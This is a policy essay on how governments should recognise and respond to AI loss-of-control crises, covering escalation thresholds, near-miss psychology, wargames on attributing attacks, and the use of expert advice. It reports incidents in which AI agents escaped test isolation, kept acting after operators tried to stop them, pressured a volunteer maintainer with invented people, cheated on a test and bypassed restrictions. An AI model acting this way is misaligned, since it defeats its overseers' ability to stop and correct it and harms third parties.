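A usable threshold would combine these ideas. It needs conditions that officials can check with the information they have, a way to count related incidents together, and at least one trigger that does not require harm to have occurred. It should also specify who must act, how quickly, and what they should do when evidence is missing.

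Suppose a government adopts the following rule. Officials must bring ministers together within four hours if either of these things happens:

- AI incidents in the same seven days have the same suspected cause and together affect more than 100,000 people.
- An hour after its operator tried to stop it, an AI agent is still acting outside its instructions, or the operator can't show that it has stopped.

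The table applies the rule to an incident made up for illustration. Every detail is invented except the figure of 100,000, which comes from the financial rules.

| Time | What officials know | People affected so far | Must ministers meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9am | A hospital group's booking system has cancelled appointments | 30,000 | No |
| Tuesday, 2pm | A payroll company's records have changed without explanation | 75,000 | No, because nobody has linked the two |
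| Wednesday, 10am | A second hospital group has lost bookings, and investigators have found the same AI agent in all three organisations | 115,000 | Yes, under the first condition |
| Wednesday, noon | The developer revoked the agent's access at 11am, but changes are still coming from another account | 115,000 | Yes, under the second condition too |

None of the three failures affects 100,000 people by itself, so a rule that treated them separately would not bring in ministers. California's thresholds would not bring them in either, because nobody has died and the losses are far below $1 billion. The second condition could have applied as early as Monday, regardless of the number of patients, if the hospital had tried and failed to switch off the agent.

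The rule would have worked less well in July 2026. The agents' return to the internet on 8 July, after OpenAI had closed their known routes, arguably met the second condition three days before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI didn't know that its agents were communicating, so it would have had nothing to report. Gomez and colleagues note that a trigger depends on definitions, and both depend on somebody having the data. A threshold is therefore of limited use without monitoring that can detect when it is met.

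Governments could look for earlier signs. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven that organisations should watch for before any threshold is crossed, including scheming, manipulation and deception by a model. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests tying pre-planned safety measures to tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. Officials would then at least know in advance which models needed a faster response. A minister who relied on these signs would still depend on the people who run the tests.

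Precise thresholds could cause problems. Officials may feel free to do nothing until an incident reaches the threshold, and the next incident may not resemble the ones the drafters imagined. If the threshold is too low, ministers will attend so many meetings about false alarms that they start sending their deputies. The looser British wording, which covers rare or unique events, avoids some of these problems. A sensible compromise would let officials escalate at any time but require them to do so once an incident meets a fixed condition.

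False alarms also do less harm if crossing the threshold leads only to a meeting, because calling six ministers together by mistake wastes only an afternoon. Disconnecting a network by mistake could do great damage, so governments that treat declaring a crisis and shutting something down as one decision will set the threshold for both too high.

### Why near misses reassure people

Ministers will also judge an incident partly by how earlier ones ended. Those have ended fairly well so far, which could make the next warning easier to dismiss. Psychologists have studied this effect in near misses, events that could well have ended in disaster but didn't because of luck.

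Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same careless decisions in every version of the story, skipping some checks under time pressure. Each participant read one of three endings, in which the mission succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by chance. Participants rated the manager about as well after the lucky escape as after the success, but their ratings after the failure were significantly different.

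Dillon and Tinsley then had people choose between a safer and a riskier course while operating a simulated Mars rover. Everyone saw the same information about how often things went wrong, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the riskier course.

Dillon and Tinsley found that people who had read about near misses felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure was less probable. Their reaction therefore doesn't fit well with the rational explanation that a rover may be tougher than its designers thought if it has survived several dangerous trips. If ministers react the same way, an adviser who corrects their estimate of the odds may not change their minds.

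The way someone describes a near miss can change whether it makes people more or less cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested people's reactions to a hurricane threatening their home, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and a storm approaching an oil rig. People took more risks when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and were more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held among people with different levels of expertise.

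*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a later experiment about a hurricane. Hearing about a harmless near miss made people less likely to protect themselves than hearing about no earlier event. Dillon and Tinsley attributed the difference to optimism, which the near miss increased. People's general willingness to take risks stayed about the same.

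An official who briefs a minister on AISI's July incident could truthfully say that a volunteer refused the malicious code and that AISI ended every test within an hour of the alert. The official could also truthfully say that the agent had been active for up to three days and that only an attentive volunteer kept its code out of a public software project. The first account would probably make the meeting calmer but lead to a worse decision about the next incident.

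However, not every good outcome is luck. Tinsley and colleagues study only escapes that depended on chance, and their definition excludes last-minute rescues. Open-source projects have maintainers to check proposed changes, and the volunteer who refused the agent's code was doing that job, so it would be a mistake to treat the refusal as luck. A minister could still fairly ask how many other maintainers would have refused.

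These experiments are a limited guide to how cabinets react, because the participants were not politicians and no voters or journalists were watching them. Australia's government responded to the Medicare breach, which did little known damage, by ordering a review and promising legislation. Public anger at OpenAI's long delay may have had the same effect as the researchers' second description had in the laboratory. Near misses that never become public are more likely to reassure the few officials who hear about them.

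### The argument over the 2026 incidents

People disagree about whether the incidents of 2026 were early losses of control or ordinary failures to isolate systems during tests. Part of the disagreement is over what "loss of control" means. Stix and colleagues complain that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of the term. Both their scale and the European code of practice are broad enough to cover the Hugging Face intrusion, while newspaper headlines about systems that "go rogue" imply something more dramatic.

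The consultancy Public Digital rejects that language in *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience*, which calls the incident "far more mundane". With the safeguards deliberately relaxed, the agent pursued a hard task by the most efficient means it could find, without bad intentions. On this view, leaders should learn the familiar lesson that defences eventually fail, and practise limiting the damage and recovering quickly.

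Public Digital is right that malice is a poor explanation, but an agent can be out of control without being malicious. AISI had allowed its agent to use the internet, but not to invent people and use them to pressure a volunteer. A gap in a sandbox explains how an agent reached a real target, but not why the agent attacked it.

The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* takes a middle position. It places the recent incidents on the "lower rungs" of a ladder that runs from wrong recommendations up to systems nobody can bring back under control. It also proposes a test that doesn't depend on intent. Under this test, control over an operation has failed if the people responsible can't prevent, interrupt or contain serious unauthorised actions in the time available. If there isn't enough evidence to tell, control is "unverified", and the organisation should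 reduce the system's permissions until it knows more.

In the two July incidents, AISI contained its agents once it knew what they were doing, but OpenAI tried to close its agents' routes and failed. By this test, only the OpenAI incident was a temporary loss of control over the operation, even though it did limited damage.

Failed test isolation is most convincing as an explanation for the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, where the agents were taking hacking tests. It is weaker for the Medicare breach, in which OpenAI had asked an agent to research health spending. On 9 October, Anthropic described further unintended actions by its Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing restrictions to reach data. According to Eurasia Review, Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact, but several of the cases happened during regular use, so better sandboxes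 would not have prevented them. A minister who thinks of the July incidents as laboratory accidents could easily misread a report of similar behaviour by an agent at an ordinary company.

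## Working out who or what is responsible

Once ministers accept that they face a crisis, they need to know who or what is behind it. This judgement, called attribution, is hard after any cyberattack, because attackers route their traffic through other people's machines. AI agents add the possibility that nobody ordered the attack. Investigators can also find out what carried out an attack without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face, for instance, knew that AI agents had broken in, but it took several more days for anyone to establish whose they were.

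### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND had already put this problem to American officials and researchers in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published in October, reports on four runs held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as a US principals committee advising the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each two-hour run had two turns and required no preparation. RAND set the scenario in late 2025 or early 2026 and told players to assume that technology and world politics had not changed much.

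The players represented the interests of the office they were given, but did not have to imitate whoever held it. RAND counted them by background:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
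| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Principals filled only seven of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33. The former officials included deputy secretaries, who rank just below the cabinet. Smith and colleagues imply that every group included principals, but their own count shows none in the third run. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of people with government experience, so the findings reflect how analysts reason at least as much as how cabinet members do.

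In the first turn, the committee met after a huge cyberattack across the United States had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, leaving 26 people dead in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world but did not identify the attacker. The players still had to recommend a response. Their options included military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems in case AI agents were spreading through them.

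Every group argued about who or what was most likely responsible, because the answer changed what they wanted to do. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had acted without anyone controlling it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

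The players concluded that they could not do all of this at once, and Smith and colleagues call the preferred responses "mutually incompatible". The United States would struggle to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking the Chinese government for deep cooperation against an agent loose on both countries' networks. A mistake in either direction would also be hard to reverse. If the president sent warships and then learned that no state was involved, Chinese leaders would have little reason to trust a request for help. If the president shared details of vulnerable American networks and China turned out to be the attacker, he would have helped it choose targets.

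This may overstate the conflict a little, since rival governments can talk while their forces are on alert, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did during the Cuban missile crisis. But the players had in mind much more than an exchange of letters. To lock down networks together, each country would have to reveal a good deal about its own systems.

The players' diplomacy depended mainly on whether China was responsible, because they wanted its help against either terrorists or an uncontrolled agent. This made the choice simpler than a list of three or more suspects suggests. A president might be able to rule China out days before anyone could name the real cause, and could start asking for help then.

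Even this narrower question could take time to answer. A report on cyber war games carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure whether a government was behind an attack. One player said, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action." In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players did not know whether more attacks were coming, and this uncertainty pushed them towards aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. A real president would probably feel pressure both to wait and to act, and might be tempted to resolve the uncertainty by treating the leading suspect as guilty.

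### What the players would do anyway

The players looked for no-regret actions, meaning measures worth taking whichever explanation proved true. They found three:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

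A committee can order these actions in the first hour, while its members still disagree about China's role. The actions make sense whoever is responsible, but they could still be mistakes for other reasons. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital that depends on it, and the government might pick the wrong data centre. The players were aware of some of these difficulties. They doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown, and they didn't know which systems were most at risk. Lacking anything better, they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too general to identify the machines to disconnect.

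They also wanted the government to be able to analyse AI-enabled attacks quickly. Investigators would have to find out where an agent came from or who owned it, and whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. Identifying the owner wouldn't settle whether the attack was deliberate. OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face but had not told them to do it, and a state could lose control of an agent it had built as a weapon. Many players expected the government to need help from AI companies, because they have most of the expertise. This could be awkward if a company's own agent was a suspect.

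In the second turn, set a week later, RAND told the players that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through systems worldwide and had begun taking control of factories. Nobody knew their motives. Real investigators might not be able to attribute an attack this firmly within a week.

All four groups now wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. These weapons would also destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery. Players discussed capturing copies of the AI model to study, and at least some in every run thought defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI. Players also worried that hostile states would exploit the confusion and asked for ways to deter them.

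Every group considered cooperation with other countries, including China, vital. They wanted a private channel to the Chinese government that both sides had set up beforehand. The United States announced such a channel in September 2026. One group realised that agents this widespread would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the committee might not be able to trust its own calls. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy potentially dangerous machines. Supporters saw this as a kind of civil defence, while opponents feared that vigilantes would wreck things needed to end the crisis.

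The agents in the exercise did not communicate, so players had to guess their goals. The players asked for a psychological analysis of what might motivate such an agent and how anyone could talk to it. Knowing what an agent is trying to achieve would help predict what it will do next and how it will react to losing access to a network.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, an official trying to infer a motive from the target would probably have suspected theft or sabotage. Only the agents' own messages and reasoning showed that many of them were trying to cheat on a test. Officials are therefore likely to learn more from a developer's instructions and records than from a psychological profile, provided someone can find the developer. They should also be careful about assuming that they are dealing with a single mind, since many of the agents on the message board did not join the attack.

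### Updating a first guess

A leader in the first turn of Robot Insurgency has to revise an initial suspicion as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives a consistent way to do this. It multiplies the probability of each explanation before the news arrived by the likelihood, which is how probable the news would be if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the new probabilities.

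This example and its numbers are invented. A president's advisers think there is a 70% chance that a state attacked, and China is the only state they seriously suspect. They put terrorists at 20% and uncontrolled AI agents at 10%. They then learn that the attack has hit China as badly as their own country. They think this would be very unlikely if China were the attacker (5%), fairly unlikely if terrorists were (20%), and quite likely if agents were spreading from network to network by themselves (80%).

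| Explanation | Probability before the news | Likelihood of the news | Product | Probability after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State (China) | 70% | 0.05 | 0.035 | 23% |
| Terrorists | 20% | 0.2 | 0.040 | 26% |
| Uncontrolled AI | 10% | 0.8 | 0.080 | 52% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.155 | 100% |

The probability for uncontrolled AI, for instance, is 0.080 divided by 0.155, or about 52%. (The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) The news has made the least likely explanation the most likely one. The change is large because the advisers thought the news was 16 times as likely if an uncontrolled AI was responsible as it was if China had attacked.

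The president still can't simply act as if uncontrolled AI were the cause. There is a 48% chance that it isn't, and a 23% chance that China is responsible. The damage each mistake would do also matters.

Suppose that full cooperation with China, including sharing details of vulnerable networks, would be worth 10 points if the cause was uncontrolled AI and 4 points if it was terrorists. If China was the attacker, cooperation would cost 30 points, because it would expose American defences. The average result is found by multiplying each value by its probability:

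(0.52 × 10) + (0.26 × 4) − (0.23 × 30) ≈ −0.6

(The answer uses the unrounded probabilities.) Cooperation is slightly worse than doing nothing, even though uncontrolled AI is the most likely cause and there is a 77% chance that China is innocent. If isolating a few data centres would be worth 3 points under all three explanations, the president should do that first, whatever the advisers believe about China's role.

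More investigation could then change the decision about cooperation. If new evidence halved the probability of a Chinese attack to about 11%, and the other two explanations stayed in the same proportion to each other, cooperation would be worth about 3.7 points. The president could decide without certainty, as long as the evidence made the worst mistake unlikely enough. But waiting for that evidence is also risky if the agents are still spreading.

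These results depend on the likelihoods the advisers chose, and their 5% chance that a Chinese cyberweapon would cause serious damage in China may be too low. States sometimes damage their own side. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine around the world and hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. An adviser who remembered this might put the chance at 30%. Changing only that estimate raises the probability of a Chinese attack from 23% to 64% and lowers the probability of uncontrolled AI to 24%.

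Few politicians would do this arithmetic during a crisis, and many experts dislike it too. Some scientists involved in the American response to swine flu in 1976 estimated the chances of an epidemic, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper, and the estimates played no part in the decision. Such numbers are probably most useful for exposing disagreements. Two advisers who both call a Chinese attack "unlikely" may never notice that one means 5% and the other means 30%. If they give the numbers, the president can ask why they differ, and the advisers can argue about NotPetya in the meeting.

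The table also leaves out mixed causes. China could have built an agent and lost control of it, or terrorists could have released an open-weight model that then went beyond their instructions. In the first case, the Chinese government might be responsible for the attack and also badly want help stopping it, a possibility that a president would miss by asking only whether China or an AI was responsible.

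### Ambiguous reports about a laboratory

The advisers in the invented example knew that an attack had happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation, held at a symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025, in which even that was uncertain. Players represented US government bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, and foreign actors including China. They began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a laboratory developing advanced AI.

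Later information complicated the picture with signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. China had also possibly achieved artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at every intellectual task. The teams had to work out how to verify this information, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the danger and what the law allowed. One participant, Peter Huang, complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for this, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every case.

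The institute's short account describes the questions the teams faced but not what they decided, so it is weaker evidence than RAND's report. But in its scenario, unlike in Robot Insurgency, it is possible that nothing has gone wrong. When a government hears that a laboratory may have lost control of a model, the claim could come from a mistaken source, a rumour, or a rival spreading a false story. This makes no-regret actions harder to find. If nothing had gone wrong, quietly asking the laboratory to preserve its records would do little harm, but raiding its offices would do a lot.

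Signs of foreign interference would not rule out a loss of control. Spies might have tampered with a model that later acted on its own, or might have broken in for unrelated reasons. The laboratory would probably have the best evidence, but it would also have an interest in blaming a foreign government, because being attacked is less embarrassing than losing control of its own system. Ministers should ask to see the logs behind the laboratory's explanation, even if they believe the people giving it.

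### Why a familiar enemy comes to mind first

In February 1998, the US government briefly suspected Iraq of a cyberattack that teenagers had carried out. Intruders had entered at least 11 military computer systems, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2023). At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq was obstructing weapons inspectors. Investigators found that the intruders had passed through Emirnet, a United Arab Emirates internet provider that was one of the few online gateways into Iraq.

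John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, warned President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reports that the hackers turned out to be two 16-year-olds in California, with help from a teenager in Israel.

The suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had a motive and the timing fitted. But the trail also ran through Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan. The Emirati connection probably stood out because officials were already thinking about Iraq. Hamre later explained in DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* that the preparations in the Gulf had made officials particularly worried about a link. After about a week they thought ordinary hackers were probably responsible, but the overseas connections kept them from being sure.

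While investigators were unsure who was responsible, they blocked the intruders from new systems without alerting them, and steered them towards systems they had already entered, where they could download only essentially worthless material. Pacific Command told its staff to install security patches. These were no-regret actions, since they made sense whether the intruders were Iraqi agents or bored teenagers. They also gave investigators time to trace the intrusions to a house in Cloverdale, California, which took about three weeks.

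Political scientists have studied how leaders use historical analogies to understand unclear situations. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used interviews and declassified documents to study the American decisions to intervene in Vietnam in 1965. He argues that leaders use analogies to think, as well as to justify decisions they have already made. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, lists the six functions that Khong identified: analogies help leaders define the situation, judge the stakes, find a possible response, estimate whether it will work, decide whether it is morally right, and see its dangers.

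An analogy can therefore settle who or what is responsible before investigators have any evidence. In Robot Insurgency, two advisers could describe the same 26 deaths and failed power systems with different analogies. An adviser who calls the attack "another Pearl Harbor" implies that a hostile state has struck, that the country's survival is at stake and that the proper answer is war. This makes retaliation seem just and hesitation seem dangerous. An adviser who compares the attack to a pandemic implies that something is spreading without intent, that every country is at risk and that governments should isolate the source and share what they know.

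Leaders choosing between historical comparisons tend to favour those that are easy to recall and those that look similar on the surface. Psychologists call these habits availability and representativeness, and Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, uses them to explain why the Obama administration thought about Afghanistan in terms of Vietnam. Mumford cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that politicians also draw on their own experience, on events that marked their generation, and on the last war. Mumford also quotes the historian Ernest May's complaint that policymakers usually seize on the first analogy that occurs to them and don't look for others.

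Each of these habits makes officials more likely to suspect China first, rather than uncontrolled AI. American officials have had years of briefings on Chinese hackers, but none has lived through a national disaster caused by AI agents acting alone. A cyberattack by a state may also look like one by uncontrolled agents at first, because both exploit the same software flaws. Rehearsals can strengthen the tendency to suspect China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of two congressional committees played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. The players knew from the start that China was their opponent.

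Suspecting a familiar enemy can be reasonable. China does conduct a great deal of hacking, and the hypothetical advisers' 70% estimate would be a defensible starting point if it reflected how often each kind of culprit had been responsible for similar attacks. The advisers would go wrong if they kept returning to that estimate after the evidence changed. A leader who has settled on an analogy may dismiss the news that China is suffering too, perhaps as a trick.

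Leaders may rely on precedents even when faced with something as strange as an AI acting alone. *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations* (Houghton, 1996) examines how the Carter administration handled the Iran hostage crisis, which seemed largely unprecedented to the people dealing with it, and argues that analogies may still play a crucial role in such cases. According to Mumford's summary, Houghton found that leaders combine parts of several analogies or exaggerate how closely a favourite one fits. Officials facing uncontrolled agents might likewise borrow the idea of an enemy from war and the idea of contagion from medicine, and end up with a plan that suits neither an enemy nor a contagion.

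A leader may keep relying on a historical analogy even when a colleague disputes it. Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, recalls that President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself, "To give in = another Munich", while considering a massive intervention in Vietnam. He meant the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but failed to persuade him. Johnson had no audience to persuade in a private note, so it supports Khong's view that analogies shape private reasoning. It does not prove that the analogy decided the matter, because Johnson also feared being attacked at home as soft on communism.

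Leaders also have reason to use historical analogies to win public support. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* reports experiments in which analogies increased Americans' confidence in their leaders' foreign policy decisions. A president who calls an incident another Pearl Harbor may gain support at first, but would find it difficult to announce a week later that nobody had attacked. It would be safer to describe only the damage until investigators know more.

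May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, did not think leaders could stop comparing the present with the past. Kritik Bakış's *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* explains that they advised leaders to look for crucial differences as well as similarities. Before comparing anything, officials should separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume.

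One of Neustadt and May's examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006) recounts how American health officials, worried by memories of the 1918 influenza pandemic, began a mass vaccination campaign against a pandemic that never came. One of the government's advisers, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would persuade them to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, but his colleagues did not pursue the question. Neustadt and May thought that leaders should ask a similar question whenever a decision rests on a presumption.

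In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the committee knew that 26 people had died and that similar attacks had occurred abroad. It was unclear whether anyone was directing the attack, and some players could only presume that China was. The attack struck water and power systems, as Americans feared Chinese hackers would, but it had also spread worldwide, and that difference deserved more attention than the similarity. The players could then have asked Alexander's question about China, which is what new evidence would change their presumption. Serious damage to Chinese networks would have counted against it, and so would a developer's logs showing that one of its own agents had started the attack. If the players had agreed on what evidence mattered before recommending any move in the Taiwan Strait, the intelligence agencies would have known what to look for first.

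## How leaders use expert advice they cannot check

Once ministers have agreed what evidence would change their minds, they still need someone to interpret it. Few heads of government could read an AI agent's logs, so they would rely on specialists, who disagree about how likely loss of control is. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but severe enough to take seriously.

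The wording of a question can also change experts' estimates. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, asked about the same outcomes resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is a narrower case of the first and can't be more likely, so the wording probably explains much of the difference.

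Leaders can also be misled when experts disagree about both likelihood and severity. In a hypothetical case, a prime minister asks two equally trusted advisers about an AI agent that may be spreading.

| | Chance that it spreads | People harmed if it does | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Second adviser | 2% | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Average | 11% | 500,500 | 10,100 |

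If the prime minister multiplies the average of the two probabilities by the average of the two harm estimates, the result is about 55,000 people. That is more than five times the correct average, and far more than even the gloomier adviser expects. It is too high because it combines one adviser's high probability with the other's enormous estimate of harm, and neither adviser believes in that combination. Officials preparing a briefing should therefore keep each expert's two estimates together.

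The British government relied on experts it could not check for two years during the Covid-19 pandemic. A public inquiry has since examined how it used them, and 166 witnesses gave oral evidence about the political decisions (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Expert advice on AI is probably less reliable than the advice ministers received on Covid-19. Scientists had studied epidemics for generations, and few of those advising ministers worked for a company that stood to lose from the decisions.

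### How advice reached Boris Johnson

Most scientific advice came through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings together experts from government, universities and industry during a crisis. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the inquiry chair's report on political decision-making, describes how specialist groups of modellers and behavioural scientists sent their work to SAGE, which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. SAGE's secretariat then wrote minutes that gave a single central view. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, briefed Prime Minister Boris Johnson in person.

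Johnson heard a summary of a summary, though from two capable scientists, Whitty and Vallance. The minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally recorded how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who sat on the modelling group, told the inquiry that a single view gives ministers too few options and steers them towards a particular course of action. Whitty replied that he and Vallance had tried to convey the range of opinion when they spoke to Johnson. That helped only people who were in the room or read a good note of the meeting.

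Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended giving ministers a single view. If advisers gave a prime minister several conflicting opinions, he argued, the prime minister would ask which one to listen to, and policy would then rest on one person's judgement. Hallett largely agreed. Reaching a consensus added at most two days, and she thought the result was worth the wait. But she wanted future minutes to include the group's level of confidence, the causes of any uncertainty, and a range of options for ministers.

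Van-Tam's argument works best when most experts have views fairly close to the central one. Suppose half of a panel on AI put the chance of an agent spreading at 1% and the other half at 60%. The average is about 30%, which nobody on the panel believes. A minister who heard only that figure would not know to ask why the panel was split, and engineers might be able to test the point of disagreement that afternoon.

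The scientists also guessed at what politicians would accept. John Edmunds, another modeller, said his group had been slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because he wasn't sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers had not told the group what they were trying to achieve or what they had ruled out. As a result, the experts had partly narrowed the options before any minister saw them. A prime minister can reduce this risk by telling advisers to analyse measures that seem politically impossible.

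On 20 September 2020, Johnson met scientists who dissented from the official advice, along with Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Hearing dissenters is sensible, but a leader who can't judge the science may give a few confident dissenters as much weight as a large group that has already tested their arguments. Having members of that group answer the dissenters in the same meeting would help.

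Economic advice was much weaker, because SAGE had no economic counterpart. In September 2020 the Treasury, the finance ministry, prepared a paper for the chancellor on a proposed "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to interrupt the virus's spread. The paper called the economic effects catastrophic and advised the chancellor to "push back strongly", but it contained no analysis of what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker. The Treasury's chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the inquiry that the uncertainties were too great for reliable predictions. If so, they also made the paper's prediction of catastrophe unreliable.

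### What ministers misunderstood

Vallance's private evening notes record Johnson's difficulties with the science. In June 2020 Vallance wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". A treatment that halves a patient's relative risk of dying might cut the absolute risk from 20% to 10%, or from 0.002% to 0.001%. The relative figure sounds equally impressive in both cases, but only the first treatment would save many lives.

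In July, Johnson struggled with doubling times. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week. A leader who assumes that cases will continue at today's rate during a week's delay will badly underestimate how many infections the delay adds.

These notes are one tired official's impressions, and Vallance told the inquiry that Johnson was not uniquely bad at this. Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, said many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to follow technical material. This lack of confidence could do more harm than the gaps in their knowledge, because a minister too embarrassed to ask a basic question may approve a decision without understanding it.

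The most important confusion in public was between forecasts and scenarios. A forecast estimates what will happen, such as the number of cases next week, while a scenario shows what would happen under stated assumptions. In autumn 2020 modellers drafted reasonable worst-case scenarios, which describe the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. The government used them to help justify a second lockdown in England. When events turned out differently, the press and some politicians attacked the modellers as if the scenarios had been failed forecasts.

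Leaders can make the same mistake with AI tests. Researchers might give an agent stolen passwords in a laboratory and find that it can copy itself onto another company's servers. The test shows what could happen if an agent got hold of such passwords, but not how likely that is. A minister who reads the result as a forecast will be too frightened by it and then, when nothing happens, too dismissive of the next test.

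Hallett recommended that governments prepare a short training module on core scientific and modelling concepts in advance and give it to decision-makers at the start of an emergency. Ministers would probably absorb more of it before the emergency, when they have time to admit what they don't know.

### "Following the science"

UK ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. They meant to reassure people, but the phrase suggested that scientists were making the decisions. A submission in defence of SAGE, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), calls the phrase unhelpful where it obscures the fact that scientists advise and elected politicians decide.

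Whitty thought the phrase potentially misleading, because ministers were also, rightly, weighing economic, social and diplomatic considerations. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, said ministers had used it to shield themselves when decisions were unpopular. Johnson told the inquiry that a conversation with Whitty on 28 February had shown him the phrase's limits, since only elected politicians could settle such moral dilemmas, but his government kept using it. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, saw no problem with it, because politicians there had considered the advice and then decided for themselves. But the public could not see those private deliberations and could judge only what ministers said.

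The phrase was also hard to test because the government did not publish SAGE's minutes until 29 May 2020. For more than two months, people could not see what science their leaders were following. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* uses messages and photographs from inside Downing Street to show how decisions were made. Ministers did not always ask for scientific advice. Another BBC report describes how the Treasury devised Eat Out to Help Out, an August 2020 scheme to support restaurants, without consulting scientists.

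Hallett concluded that the phrase had obscured ministers' accountability and might have contributed to the abuse of scientists. In its March 2026 response, the UK government acknowledged a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent and methodical way.

A leader facing uncontrolled AI agents would be tempted to use a similar phrase, because the subject is even less familiar to voters. Engineers can estimate how likely an agent is to spread if a network stays connected, but they have no special authority to say how many cancelled operations or missed wages would be acceptable if the network were disconnected.

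### The cost of a week

By 13 March 2020 it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than officials had estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Two days later Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, messaged him that Vallance supported changing course to keep the health service from collapsing. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and isolate if they were ill, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown.

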